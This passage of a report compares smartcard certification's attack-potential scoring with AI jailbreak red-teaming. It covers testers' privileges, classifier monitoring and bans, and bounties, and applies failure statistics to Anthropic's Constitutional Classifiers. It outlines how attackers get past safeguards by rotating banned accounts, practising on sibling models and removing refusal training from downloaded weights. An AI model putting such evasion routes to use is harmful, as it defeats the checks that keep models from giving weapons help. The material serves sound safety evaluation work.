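| The human with tools | Time 2, expertise 0, equipment 1 | 3 points |
| The price of the whole attack | Expert: 120 hours at an assumed €100 an hour. Agent: usage fees | €12,000 with the expert, €15,000 with the agent |

Rating the skill and tools a human would need without AI keeps new scores comparable with old ones, and the scores don't change whenever a better model comes out. But real attackers will use AI if it helps, so this method overstates the difficulty of an attack.

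Rating the human with tools is closest to certification practice, since the easiest successful attack sets a product's rating and ENISA counts software and online services as equipment. ENISA also expects to revise its equipment tables as computing power grows and tools get cheaper. But the table doesn't count the €15,000, because its price bands apply to buying equipment. An attack that uses €500 of a model's time could therefore score the same as one that uses €500,000. If agents become good enough, nearly every jailbreak will also score 0 for expertise, so that factor will no longer help tell them apart.

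An evaluator can price the whole attack by expressing wages, computing and usage fees in one unit and taking the cheapest combination. In this example the expert is slightly cheaper, although the points rate the agent's route as far easier. Magic's threshold is already partly a price. But prices change quickly, and they don't show who can buy. Someone planning a biological attack can't simply hire an expert for €12,000, because most experts would refuse and some would call the police. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards doesn't have to persuade anyone. An agent that replaces an expert can therefore help a lone attacker a great deal, even if it costs more.

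The human with tools is the best basis for a score, because safeguards have to stop that attacker. Beside the score, the report should list the price, the agent's name and version, and what the human contributed. Testers can then repeat the attack when a better agent comes out and update the rating.

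## Inside knowledge, access and the tester's privileges

An attacker also needs access to the product and may need information that its developer keeps secret. Evaluators often get more of both than a criminal could, and smartcard certification has rules for removing that advantage from the score. AI developers give testers similar help but don't always describe it when they publish the results.

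### Levels of inside knowledge

ENISA grades information about a smartcard by how closely the developer guards it, rather than by how useful it would be to an attacker.

| Level | How the developer protects the information |
|---|---|
| Public | Anyone can easily get it, or the developer gives it to any customer |
| Restricted | Other organisations can have it only under a non-disclosure agreement |
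| Sensitive | Only particular teams have it, on secure computer systems; outsiders need a specific contract and a need to know |
| Critical | Only teams with a strict need to know have it, at sites that can detect and block intruders |
| Critical+ | Only a few individuals have it, and extracting anything useful would take so much work that the developer would probably notice, even if an employee helped |
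| Not practical | It exists only inside highly secured computer systems |

A developer can't get a high level for information just by calling it secret. For sensitive and critical information, ENISA requires an audit of the site. Showing the information to an authorised evaluation laboratory doesn't lower its level, because the score reflects what an outsider would have to do to get the information.

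Evaluators may have inside information that the attack doesn't need. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which covers products such as payment terminals, tells them to explain why an attacker couldn't replace critical information with more time and skill. An attacker who doesn't know how an AI classifier works can likewise send it many requests and note which ones it blocks. If two weeks of this would reveal enough, the rater should score the two weeks and leave out the inside knowledge.

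Some knowledge of Fable 5's safeguards is public. Anthropic has published a list of the cyber activities that its classifiers should block. It also explains in the model's system card that a small probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, then passes anything suspicious to a second model. Details that Anthropic shares only with trusted testers would probably count as restricted or sensitive, and the classifiers' weights might count as critical. But assigning these levels with confidence would require knowing how many employees and contractors can open the files.

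### The window of opportunity

The general method in Common Criteria (2022) scores how much access an attack needs, because long access makes discovery more likely. Some attacks need a lot of preparation elsewhere but only brief access to the product. Others are impossible in the time available. If a system changes its key every week and the attack takes two weeks, the window of opportunity is rated "none" and the attack doesn't count. The same applies if regular patrols would catch the attacker first, but Common Criteria warns that this reasoning doesn't work for a product that attackers can reach over a network.

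For smartcards, ENISA counts the cards an attack needs instead. An attack may need many because it works on only some cards, destroys some, or combines information from several. For payment terminals and similar devices, ENISA scores both the number of samples and the window. It rates the window as easy if the attack needs less than an hour of access and difficult if it needs a week or more. Scoring both makes sense for a thief who can study one terminal at home but has to tamper with another in a shop.

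AI models that companies run on their own computers also need both measures. The attacker works in private, but the developer can see every request and respond in several ways:

- **Rate limits** make the attack take longer, as the lockout does in Common Criteria's login example, so elapsed time already includes them.
- **Bans** use up accounts, much as a failed attack can destroy a card.
- **Identity checks** make each new account harder to get.
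- **Monitoring** can lead to a ban or a fix after the conversation has ended. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days.

Suppose an attacker sets off 400 alerts while looking for a jailbreak. If the developer bans each account after 10 alerts, the attacker needs about 40 accounts. If each account counts as a sample and the work takes less than a month, this adds 4 points on the general table and 2 for identification on the smartcard table. If the developer bans accounts after three alerts, the attacker needs 134 accounts, which adds 10 points on the general table but only 3 on the smartcard table. The smartcard figure is reasonable if opening an account requires only an email address, and the general figure is reasonable if it requires a passport. A report therefore needs to state the number of accounts and what is required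 to open one.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that by the end of several months of joint work on safeguards against biological misuse, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks that evaded the whole system, but only by using sophisticated techniques and setting off many alerts. OpenAI concludes that monitoring would probably flag an attacker who tried this and eventually lead to a ban. It doesn't say how many alerts there were or how many trigger a ban. A ban that comes after the attacker has found the jailbreak also won't stop someone else from using it on a new account.

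### Open samples and the two calculations

Open samples let a smartcard laboratory run tests that would otherwise take too long. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether a precisely aimed flash of light can make a chip reveal a key. On an ordinary card, the evaluator could have to try a huge number of positions, timings and strengths, and the card may disable itself when it detects an attack. On an open sample, the evaluator can run a test program without those defences, find the weak spots quickly, and then return to the ordinary card. Some laboratories also get samples with known secrets, so an evaluator can check the part of a key recovered so far and estimate how long the rest would take.

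Laboratories can't routinely ask for these samples. They have to describe the attack they want to test and estimate its score with and without the sample. The developer and the certification body then have to agree. ENISA says developers should refuse requests that don't specify a particular attack.

The rating has four steps:

1. The evaluator works out how a real attacker could carry out the attack on the ordinary product.
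2. The evaluator scores that version, without the open sample.
3. The evaluator scores the attack as the laboratory performed it, and adds points for the open sample. It adds 2 points if customers can get one under a non-disclosure agreement, 5 if the developer supplies only a few under strict contracts, and 9 if it never distributes them.
4. The lower total is normally the final score.

The lower total counts because an attacker could take either route. Criminals can steal an open sample or bribe someone to supply one, just as they can with secret documents.

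In the following made-up example, an open sample saves the laboratory several weeks and about a hundred cards.

| Factor | Without an open sample | With an open sample |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over a month: 5 | Under a week: 2 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 5 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 2 | Restricted: 2 |
| Access to the product | Over 100 cards: 3 | Under 10 cards: 0 |
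| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 3 |
| Open sample | Not used: 0 | Sensitive: 5 |
| **Identification** | **18** | **17** |
| **Exploitation** | **13** | **13** |
| **Total** | **31** | **30** |

Exploitation gets the same score in both columns because ENISA doesn't allow open samples in that phase. The final score is 30, one point short of the highest band. The card would have passed if the developer had never distributed its open samples. They would then have added 9 points instead of 5, raising the laboratory's version to 34 and the final score to 31.

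ENISA expects the two totals to be close, and asks for further analysis if they aren't. It also warns evaluators not to understate how much an open sample helped, because understating it could make a product fail unfairly.

The lower total counts, with one exception. If an attack is "not practical" without the open sample, perhaps because it would take more cards than anyone could realistically get, the evaluator discards the laboratory's version and the product counts as highly resistant to the attack. This applies only if the open sample is not publicly available and the developer formally states that users can't reach the function the evaluator relied on. If the developer later changes that statement, the laboratory must reassess the product.

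The exception could matter for AI models if attackers would lose thousands of accounts before finding a jailbreak that exempt testers found easily. The developer would have to confirm that no customer had a similar exemption, which might not be simple. Anthropic, for example, runs a Cyber Verification Program that gives approved users access to Opus 4.8 for security work its classifiers might otherwise block.

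### What AI testers receive

The fullest public accounts of testers' access date from 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with AISI and CAISI. OpenAI lists the access AISI had when testing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

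| Privilege | Who gave it | What an outsider would have to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased versions of the safeguards | Both | Wait for the release |
| Details of how the safeguards work | Both | Infer them by trial and error, or get them from an insider |
| A model with safeguards removed | Both | Practise on a different model |
| Live classifier scores | Anthropic | Work from whether each request gets through |
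| The reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | OpenAI | Guess why the monitor objected |
| Selected safeguards turned off | OpenAI | Defeat every layer at once |
| Exemption from account bans | OpenAI | Keep replacing accounts |

Most of these privileges correspond to open samples, because they switch off a defence or reveal something the ordinary product hides. Details of how the safeguards work belong under knowledge of the product. Anthropic also gave testers a list of known weaknesses and the exact requests it prohibits, so they could choose promising targets "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses".

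An attacker who steals a model with its safeguards removed doesn't need a jailbreak, because the model will already answer, whereas a thief with an open smartcard still has to extract the secrets from someone else's card. Testers can use an unprotected model to check how good a jailbreak's answers are, but its theft would be worse than most jailbreaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, maps the risks of giving outsiders access and proposes ways to manage them.

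The 2025 accounts describe the testers' access in detail but don't give the time AISI or CAISI needed for any particular jailbreak. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic gives the time AISI spent on the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, but doesn't say in that account whether AISI could see classifier scores or was exempt from bans. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic says AISI had early versions of Mythos 5, the same underlying model, to test its hacking ability. It's unclear whether the team attacking Fable 5's safeguards used them.

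Anthropic is clearer about some of its other tests. Entrants in the public competition could write their own instructions for the model and get help from other AI models, as long as the model they were attacking did the essential work. Ordinary paying users can do much the same. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Anthropic's automated attacker could "rewind" a conversation when the safeguards blocked it. Outsiders can also restart conversations, but they might lose their accounts if they did so hundreds of times.

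### When reports leave out the privileges

If readers don't know that testers had special access, they will think a model is easier to break than it is. Most attackers can't see how close a request came to being blocked, and they lose accounts when they fail. OpenAI says AISI found some failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to find. OpenAI benefits from that conclusion, but it is plausible given how much help AISI had.

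Testers with too little access can make the opposite error. They may run out of time or accounts before finding a weakness that a patient criminal would find in six months, which makes the model look more secure than it is. Anthropic says that, in its experience, deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. CAISI nearly missed an attack on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's system for carrying out tasks on a computer. Early access had helped CAISI understand the system's design, and it later found two flaws in the released product. It first thought attackers couldn't use them, but after further analysis it developed an attack that combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

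Leaving out the testers' privileges also makes comparisons between developers unfair. Testers will probably find more jailbreaks, and find them faster, at a company that shares its classifier scores than at one that shares nothing. If the published reports give only the hours testers spent, the more open company looks worse and has a reason to share less next time. Access is voluntary, as the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* makes clear. In September 2026 Anthropic didn't give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, although similar US organisations had it, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ITPro reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations.

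A report should therefore list each privilege, say whether the testers used it, and estimate what an outsider would have needed instead. Use matters because ENISA gives no points for test software that makes no real difference to an attack. ENISA also requires evaluators to count an advantage they gained from an open sample in an earlier evaluation. This rule would often apply to AISI, which has worked with the same developers for years. If its staff learned how a company's classifiers behave by watching live scores on one model, they would still have that knowledge when they tested the company's next model with ordinary access.

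Developers can list the kinds of access testers had without revealing anything the testers learned, which answers the possible objection that such a list would help attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published such lists without apparent difficulty.

The objection that the outsider's score would be a guess is harder to answer. Nobody knows exactly how long AISI would have taken without OpenAI's help, and the developer and the testers might give very different estimates. The best solution is to have a separate team attack the same safeguards through ordinary accounts, with bans switched on, and measure how long it takes. The original testers can't do this because they can't forget what they learned. Where a second team is too expensive, the testers can at least record how many alerts they set off, and the developer can apply its normal rules to calculate how many accounts an outsider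 would have lost.

### Related models as practice targets

Attackers who can't get an open sample may be able to buy something similar. ENISA uses "sibling product" for a product already on the market that shares important features with the one under evaluation but has fewer defences or more functions. If a laboratory uses an open sample, the developer has to analyse whether a sibling offers the same help. If it does, the evaluator lowers the points for the open sample based on how easily an attacker could get the sibling, normally to 0 if it is publicly available. If the public doesn't know that the sibling would work as a substitute, the evaluator gives 2 points for the effort of discovering this.

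AI developers often sell several models with similar safeguards. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model's safeguards match Fable 5's, with one change. Both models are public, so an attacker could practise on one before attacking the other. This helps only if the practice model lacks some defence. The attacker gains little if the same company monitors both models and bans the same people from both.

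Anthropic's public competition may have offered better practice. Entrants attacked Opus 4.8, which was protected by the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained on the same data, and they could earn rewards for jailbreaks that might have lost an ordinary user their account. The competition was a nearly free way to practise on a system similar to one that Anthropic otherwise monitored closely. But the organisers could watch every attempt, so anyone who practised there risked revealing their technique.

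Mythos 5 also fits the definition of a sibling, since it is the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic limits it to approved organisations, so it would probably count as restricted or sensitive.

The rule requires some judgement about how similar two models are. The results of Gray Swan's competition on hijacking AI agents suggest that practising on an easy target may teach an attacker very little about a hard one. Testers can check this by trying the jailbreak on both models and reporting how often it works on each.

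### Models with downloadable weights

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights and run the model on their own computers. This removes the window of opportunity as an obstacle. The attacker needs no account, and the developer can't monitor conversations, limit requests, ban anyone or recall copies that people already have. The attacker is in the same position as someone with a smartcard at home, except that a copied file costs nothing to replace.

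Attackers can also change the weights to undo the model's refusal training, and they can run the model without any separate classifiers. Davies says AISI has seen much less progress in protecting models against attackers with this access than in protecting models that companies keep on their own servers.

On the smartcard table, access would score 0 and knowledge of the weights would count as public. The difficulty of removing the safeguards would depend on time, skill and equipment, but it would matter only until someone shared an altered copy for others to download. The main remaining cost would be a computer powerful enough to run the model, which could be expensive for the largest models.

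A company may offer the same model as a download and through a monitored service. The easiest successful attack sets a product's rating, so the download would determine the rating for the model's dangerous abilities, however good the service's safeguards were. Testers who attacked only the service could accurately report that experts needed several days to break it, while anyone with a suitable computer could get the same help from an altered copy of the download.

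## What it shows when testers fail to break a model

Attack potential is a score for an attack that works, so testers who find no attack have nothing to score. Many red-team results on AI models are of this kind, such as 10a Labs' 20 hours of testing on Fable 5 or the roughly 1,000 hours of Anthropic's public competition, which produced no universal jailbreak. A reader can't tell from those figures whether the safeguards were strong or the testers were weak.

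### Failed attacks in certification

Certification is meant to make a failed attack informative by controlling which attacks the laboratory tries and how hard it tries. ENISA expects the testing of a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level, to take about three person-months, not counting the analysis on paper that comes first. It expects one to three person-months for a product built on an already certified chip. A laboratory can depart from these figures if it gives the certification body its reasons. The figures measure tester effort and don't count toward a product's score. ENISA publishes them to make evaluations more consistent, so that a clean result from one laboratory means roughly the same as one from another.

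At the same level, Common Criteria requires evaluators to list the weaknesses they suspect from the design documents and devise tests for them. Each failed attack is then evidence about a specific suspected weakness. If a test shows that the weakness isn't there, the evaluators should find out whether the error was in their analysis or in the developer's documents.

Evaluators can also extrapolate from an attack that partly works. Suppose a laboratory recovers 4 of the 16 bytes of a key in nine days, and its measurements show that it could recover the rest at the same rate. The whole key would take 36 days, so the attack scores 5 points for identification time on the smartcard table instead of 3. If the developer disputes a well-founded extrapolation, ENISA requires testing beyond the planned work, so that the laboratory doesn't drop other attacks to make room for it.

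This is harder with partial jailbreaks like AISI's on Fable 5, because the steps of a cyberattack differ from each other much more than the bytes of a key do. A classifier might block the one remaining step every time. If an attack makes no progress, there is nothing to extrapolate from.

Whatever the outcome, rule ATE_IND.2-11 requires evaluators to tell the certification body how they tested whether the security functions work, "outlining the testing approach, configuration, depth and results". AVA_VAN.5-10 requires the same for penetration testing, in which evaluators attack the product. The report is an overview that lets other evaluators judge what the laboratory did. The laboratory also keeps test documents detailed enough for another evaluator to repeat the tests and get an equivalent result.

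Common Criteria's list of what evaluators typically report under ATE_IND.2-11 covers the configurations they tested, the interfaces they chose and their reasons for choosing them, but not the hours they spent. Red-team reports on AI models often give hours or attempts but few details of which approaches failed. Developers have a good reason to withhold those details, since a list of failed approaches could save an attacker time. In certification, evaluators give the details to the certification body rather than the public.

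### Fixing the budget in advance

In a fixed-time evaluation, the scheme sets the number of working days before testing begins, and the evaluators find what they can in that time. The European standard for this is EN 17640, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It leaves the number of days to whoever runs the scheme. They assess the risks in their field, decide how strong an attacker to expect, and choose the tasks and days to match. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2026), includes an amendment and took effect on 15 July 2026. CEN's draft under the same title (2025) left the scope unchanged and added material on composition, which covers products assembled from separately evaluated parts.

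The approach is older than the standard. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, introduced the first such scheme, CSPN, experimentally in 2008. ANSSI's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau des produits des technologies de l'information* (2023) contains the current rules. Germany's agency, BSI, followed with BSZ in 2021. ANSSI and BSI's *Strengthening Cybersecurity with Fixed Time Cybersecurity Certification of IT-Products* (2022) describes how the two agencies set budgets. The figures for Spain's scheme, LINCE, come from *La certificación LINCE*, a set of slides by the evaluation laboratory jtsec.

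| Scheme | Budget |
|---|---|
| CSPN (France) | Normally 25 person-days within 8 weeks, plus 10 if essential security functions rely on cryptography; never under 15 or over 60 |
| BSZ (Germany) | 15 to 60 person-days, depending on the product |
| LINCE (Spain) | 25 days within 8 weeks |

CEN-CENELEC's *New EN 17640 ‘Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products’ helps evaluate* (2022) lists a Dutch scheme, BSPA, alongside these three as compatible with the standard. France and Germany recognise most of each other's certificates. But ANSSI and BSI warn that certificates from different national schemes are not readily comparable, because the schemes differ in important ways and some are designed to provide different levels of assurance.

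Because they have so little time, the evaluators concentrate on the features that are most critical, most exposed or most likely to contain errors, and revise the plan as they learn more. ANSSI's *Critères pour l’évaluation en vue d’une certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2024) tells them to check the easiest attacks before complicated ones. During the evaluation, the developer can't update the product, and the paying customer can't contact the laboratory unless the laboratory asks. If a product has too many known vulnerabilities to analyse in the time available, the evaluators may fail it, so a developer can't use complexity to exhaust the evaluators' time.

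CSPN uses nearly the same points table as Common Criteria's general method. A product fails if an attack on it scores 13 points or fewer, which means an attacker with enhanced-basic potential could carry it out. ANSSI says the method meets EN 17640's requirements for an assurance level of "high", though as in the EUCC, that word doesn't refer to attackers with high attack potential. CEN-CENELEC doubts that a fixed-time scheme could deal with even moderate attackers, because evaluators would probably need detailed design documents to match them.

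### What the certificate claims

A CSPN evaluation supports the conclusions that the product provides the security functions its developer described and that the evaluators could not exploit any enhanced-basic vulnerability during the evaluation. ANSSI adds that readers should treat the second conclusion with caution, since nobody can guarantee that a product has no exploitable vulnerability. A Spanish certificate printed in the country's official gazette, BOE (2025), is similarly tied to a description, confirming that one version of a Teldat router meets a security target of a stated version and date.

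The French certificate is valid for three years and covers only the version the laboratory tested. If someone later finds a vulnerability, ANSSI can suspend the certificate. The holder then has up to a month to propose a remedy and up to three months to carry it out. Unlike Anthropic in June 2026, a developer with such a certificate would at least know the deadline beforehand. But three months would be far too long for a jailbreak that gave real help with a weapon.

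An AI developer could not currently get a CSPN certificate for its classifiers. ANSSI refuses to certify functions for which it has no established state of the art, and it specifically names detection and filtering functions such as intrusion detection, file filtering and application firewalls. Evaluators consider these functions only as possible ways into the product. A classifier is much the same type of filter. A developer can pay a laboratory to propose a method for evaluating a new kind of function, but ANSSI must approve the method.

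### The arithmetic of finding nothing

When testers fail to break a model, the hours they spent can still put a lower limit on the average time needed to find a successful attack. This requires the strong assumption that testers find successful attacks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, with each hour independent of the others. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is then *e*^(−*rT*). This falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so *T* hours without success put a 95% upper bound of about 3/*T* on the rate. The average time per success is 1/*r*, so its 95% lower bound is about *T*/3, or a third of the hours spent.

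| Test without success | Hours | Average time per success is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs on one Fable 5 task | 20 | 7 hours |
| A fixed-time evaluation of 25 eight-hour days | 200 | 67 hours |
| A fixed-time evaluation of 60 eight-hour days | 480 | 160 hours |
| The public competition on Opus 4.8 | 1,000 | 330 hours |
| A test of 3,000 hours | 3,000 | 1,000 hours |

The rows can't be used to rank the products because they cover different targets and define success differently. The fixed-time rows also overstate the time spent attacking, since evaluators use part of it to install the product and read its documents.

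An attacker can succeed in far less than the average of 1,000 hours. Someone who works a single 40-hour week has about a 4% chance of succeeding. If a thousand people each try for three hours, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. The second figure is more important for a jailbreak that can spread, because once one person finds it, others can use it.

The bound also shows why certification doesn't rely on hours alone. If evaluators find no successful attack in 60 days, the largest budget the scheme allows, the result supports an average of at least 160 hours to find one, or about four weeks of one person's work. Four weeks scores 4 points on the French table, and the need for an expert adds 6. If the attack needs no inside information, special tools or difficult access, the total is 10, below the 14 a product needs to pass. The certificate therefore depends on the evaluators having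 looked in the right places, which a count of hours doesn't measure.

Announcing the number of testing hours beforehand, and publishing the result either way, prevents two kinds of error. Suppose the true average time to a successful attack is 1,000 hours and a developer commissions five separate 1,000-hour tests. Each test has a 37% chance of finding nothing, so there is a 90% chance that at least one will find nothing. If the developer publishes only the tests that found nothing, readers will overestimate the safeguards. They will also overestimate them if a developer extends a test until the testers have gone long enough without a success.

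### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-known clean result on an AI model fits the last row of the table. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers trained on examples that a model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic used a prototype to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited outsiders to attack the system. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant a single technique that got the model to answer all ten, but nobody found one.

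If testers like these find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, this supports an average of at least about 1,000 hours per jailbreak. But there are several reasons to think the constant-rate assumption was wrong, and most of them make the bound too optimistic.

The participants' skill varied, which the total hours don't show. If only 300 of the 3,000 hours came from people with a realistic chance of success, the other 2,700 add nothing, and the average for the capable group could be as low as 100 hours. Only a few of the many participants may have been serious, as in Gray Swan's competition on hijacking AI agents.

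Participants also duplicate one another's work, since most probably began with well-known techniques. If each of the 183 spent the first ten hours on the same ideas, together they covered no more in those 1,830 hours than one person could have covered in ten. That leaves about 1,180 hours of distinct work, enough to support an average of roughly 390 hours.

Learning is a more serious problem because it changes the rate even for one person. The participants averaged about 16 hours each. If an attacker has to study a classifier for 40 hours before having any real chance of beating it, a thousand people who each stop after 16 hours will find nothing, and their 16,000 hours won't show what one person could find in 100. Smartcard laboratories assign a few specialists to a product for months partly for this reason.

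The result still has some value despite these objections, because a large group tries ideas that a small team may never think of, and the prototype withstood all of them. But it had an advantage that a commercial product couldn't have, because it refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, as Anthropic acknowledged. A system that refuses nearly everything is very hard to jailbreak, so testers' failure to jailbreak a model means little unless the report also gives the rate at which the model refuses harmless questions.

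Anthropic then built a more practical version, which raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It tested this version with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% on the same model without classifiers. Since the same attempts usually worked on the unprotected model, their failure on the protected one must have been due to the classifiers rather than to weak attacks. The 3,000 hours of testing could not rule out weak attacks in this way, but a human test could include the same check if the testers first had to show that they could break an unprotected or older model.

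### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration of its classifiers to the public for a week, with eight levels to pass. Anthropic reported that 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the work. Four people passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a technique that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

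This result is statistically compatible with the earlier one, though the two seem to conflict. If the average were 1,000 hours per universal jailbreak, testers would find 3.7 on average in 3,700 hours, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. One success in 3,700 hours is compatible with an average of 780 hours or more, not far from the earlier bound. The two tests also used different tasks and probably attracted different people.

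The challenge changed the practical conclusion. After the first test, a reader could have believed that no one could find a universal jailbreak, or that finding one would take one person half a year of full-time work. The challenge lasted 168 hours, so the winner needed less time than that, including sleep. Both conclusions are compatible with the same group average, because the average describes the group's combined effort rather than its best member's. A developer that wants to know about the best member should report the hours each successful participant spent and how long the most persistent unsuccessful ones tried.

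### Bounties as evidence

A claimed bounty proves that a weakness exists, but an unclaimed one is much weaker evidence that a model is secure, because it depends on who thought the reward was worth the work. If a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours on average, a $15,000 reward pays $15 an hour. A specialist who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere would earn less from the bounty unless they expected the search to take under 150 hours. The stronger the safeguards are, the sooner such people should give up, so an unclaimed modest bounty doesn't show whether a model takes 200 hours to jailbreak or 2,000.

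Two days into the public challenge, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid the winners $55,000, or about $15 per hour of all participants' combined time. Many participants presumably joined out of curiosity or for the prestige. Those motives may attract talented people, but they give little reason to persist through weeks of dull, unsuccessful work, as a criminal or a hostile state might.

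The result of a bounty also depends on whether people report what they find. Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants to use it, or can sell it for more than the reward, won't claim the bounty. Fixed-time evaluation avoids some of these difficulties because the laboratory is paid for its time whether or not it breaks the product, and ANSSI checks the evaluators' competence before approving the laboratory. A developer could combine the two by paying a few proven specialists for a set number of hours and adding a bonus for success.

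Even then, the bound would apply only to people who work as those specialists did. It would not limit the success rate of automated search, which has since found universal jailbreaks in safeguards where long human testing had found little. FAR.AI's lower estimate of about $14,000 for Fable 5 has the opposite limitation, since it covers only automated search.

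## What the ratings caught and missed in certified hardware

A clean test result covers only the attacks that the testers tried. For smartcards, ENISA publishes a catalogue of attacks that evaluators must at least consider for every product. It includes attacks that open up the chip, disturb it with light or voltage, read its secrets from its power consumption, reactivate its test functions or abuse its software. Evaluators agree with the certification body which attacks to carry out, and ENISA encourages them to look for new ones too.

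The published catalogue gives only outlines. Lomne (2016) explains in *Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard* that JHAS, a standing expert group, maintains a confidential list of attack methods alongside the public scoring rules. Its members are European certification bodies, chip makers, card vendors and laboratories, and it has strict rules on who can join. A closed group can discuss an attack in detail without publishing instructions for criminals. FAR.AI's restricted collection of jailbreaking techniques is a partial equivalent for AI models.

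JHAS also worked out example scores for laboratories to use. Schröder's *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards* presents some early ones and what a laboratory must demonstrate to justify each. For an attack that taps a chip's internal wiring, the laboratory has to record the signal on one wire and show that the others can be reached.

The scores give chip designers a target of 31 points at the highest level. Lomne, who worked for the French agency ANSSI, illustrates this with hypothetical products.

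| Attack | Identification | Exploitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a key from unprotected encryption hardware | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| The same, with an irregular clock and masked data | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Tapping the wiring of a chip with a protective shield | 22 | 16 | 38 |

The irregular clock and masking add 12 points, although 4 of these are there because the evaluator now needs an open sample. The designer can see that the protection helps a great deal but is still 4 points short.

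### Flaws in certified products

It is harder to show that certification makes products more secure. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) used a program to match 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability for 5% of the active certificates and 7% of the archived ones. These figures are probably too low, since many flaws never reach the database. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 89% of the program's matches were correct.

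They then tested whether products that had passed more demanding evaluations had fewer or less severe flaws. Common Criteria summarises how demanding an evaluation was as an Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the product exceeded the level in at least one respect, often its AVA_VAN level.

| Measure of the evaluation | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
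|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing (ATE_IND) | −0.05 | −0.29 |

A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that a higher evaluation level always goes with fewer or milder flaws. Hardware that underwent more demanding evaluations therefore tended to have somewhat milder flaws, but almost as many of them.

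This doesn't show that the evaluations made the difference. Different kinds of product tend to aim for different levels, and an operating system will have more known flaws than a simple device whatever its certificate. Janovsky and colleagues also had no uncertified products for comparison. The most common types of flaw in the certified products, such as programs writing beyond their allotted memory, were much the same as in open-source software.

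The study provides very little evidence about smartcards, where evaluators have used attack potential most carefully. The researchers left them out of the correlations because the smartcard industry rarely reports flaws to the public database. They could match only 23 smartcard certificates to any flaw, and only two flaws were involved. One of these, ROCA, affected 16 of the certificates. For products of this kind, the best evidence comes from individual failures.

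### ROCA: weak keys from certified chips

*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec et al., 2017) described ROCA, an attack on RSA keys generated by a software library on chips made by the German company Infineon. The library built the keys from prime numbers with a special structure, which made them much easier to break than they should have been. An attacker needed only the public key, which its owner gives out freely, and never had to touch the chip.

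Nemec and colleagues estimated that one processor core could break a 1,024-bit key in less than three months and a 2,048-bit key in less than 100 years. However, 1,200 cores could break the longer key in a month.

The chips had certificates at EAL5+ or above, and the laboratory's evaluation included the library. The points table was probably not at fault. If several experts needed more than four months and specialised equipment to find the weakness, that step is worth 16 points. If someone with moderate skill then needed up to a month and hundreds of linked computers to break a 2,048-bit key, that adds 12. The total, by this reference's calculation, is 28, so a chip that had to score 31 would have failed even on these generous assumptions.

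More likely, nobody considered the attack. The early JHAS list that Schröder reproduces has no entry for keys that are weak because of their structure. It has one for attacks on random number generators, but ROCA did not depend on a faulty generator.

After the discovery, certificates were of limited help in finding the affected products. Estonia used the library in its national identity cards, which citizens could use to vote online. According to Janovsky and colleagues, a warning went to all EU members on 20 June 2017, but it named two products from a company that had built on Infineon's chips and didn't mention Infineon. Estonia's government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections. Its cards used a different certified chip with the same library, so even someone who followed the references from the named products' certificates would have missed the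 cards.

### TPM-FAIL: a known type of attack

Most modern computers have a trusted platform module (TPM), which is designed to keep cryptographic keys safe even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) measured how long several TPMs took to produce digital signatures. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, and a chip made by STMicroelectronics signed slightly faster when that number was small. After timing fewer than 40,000 signatures, the researchers could calculate the chip's private key.

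The chip was certified at EAL4+ in 2018, only a year before the researchers reported the flaw. The security requirements for certified TPMs explicitly include resistance to timing attacks, which researchers had been publishing for more than two decades.

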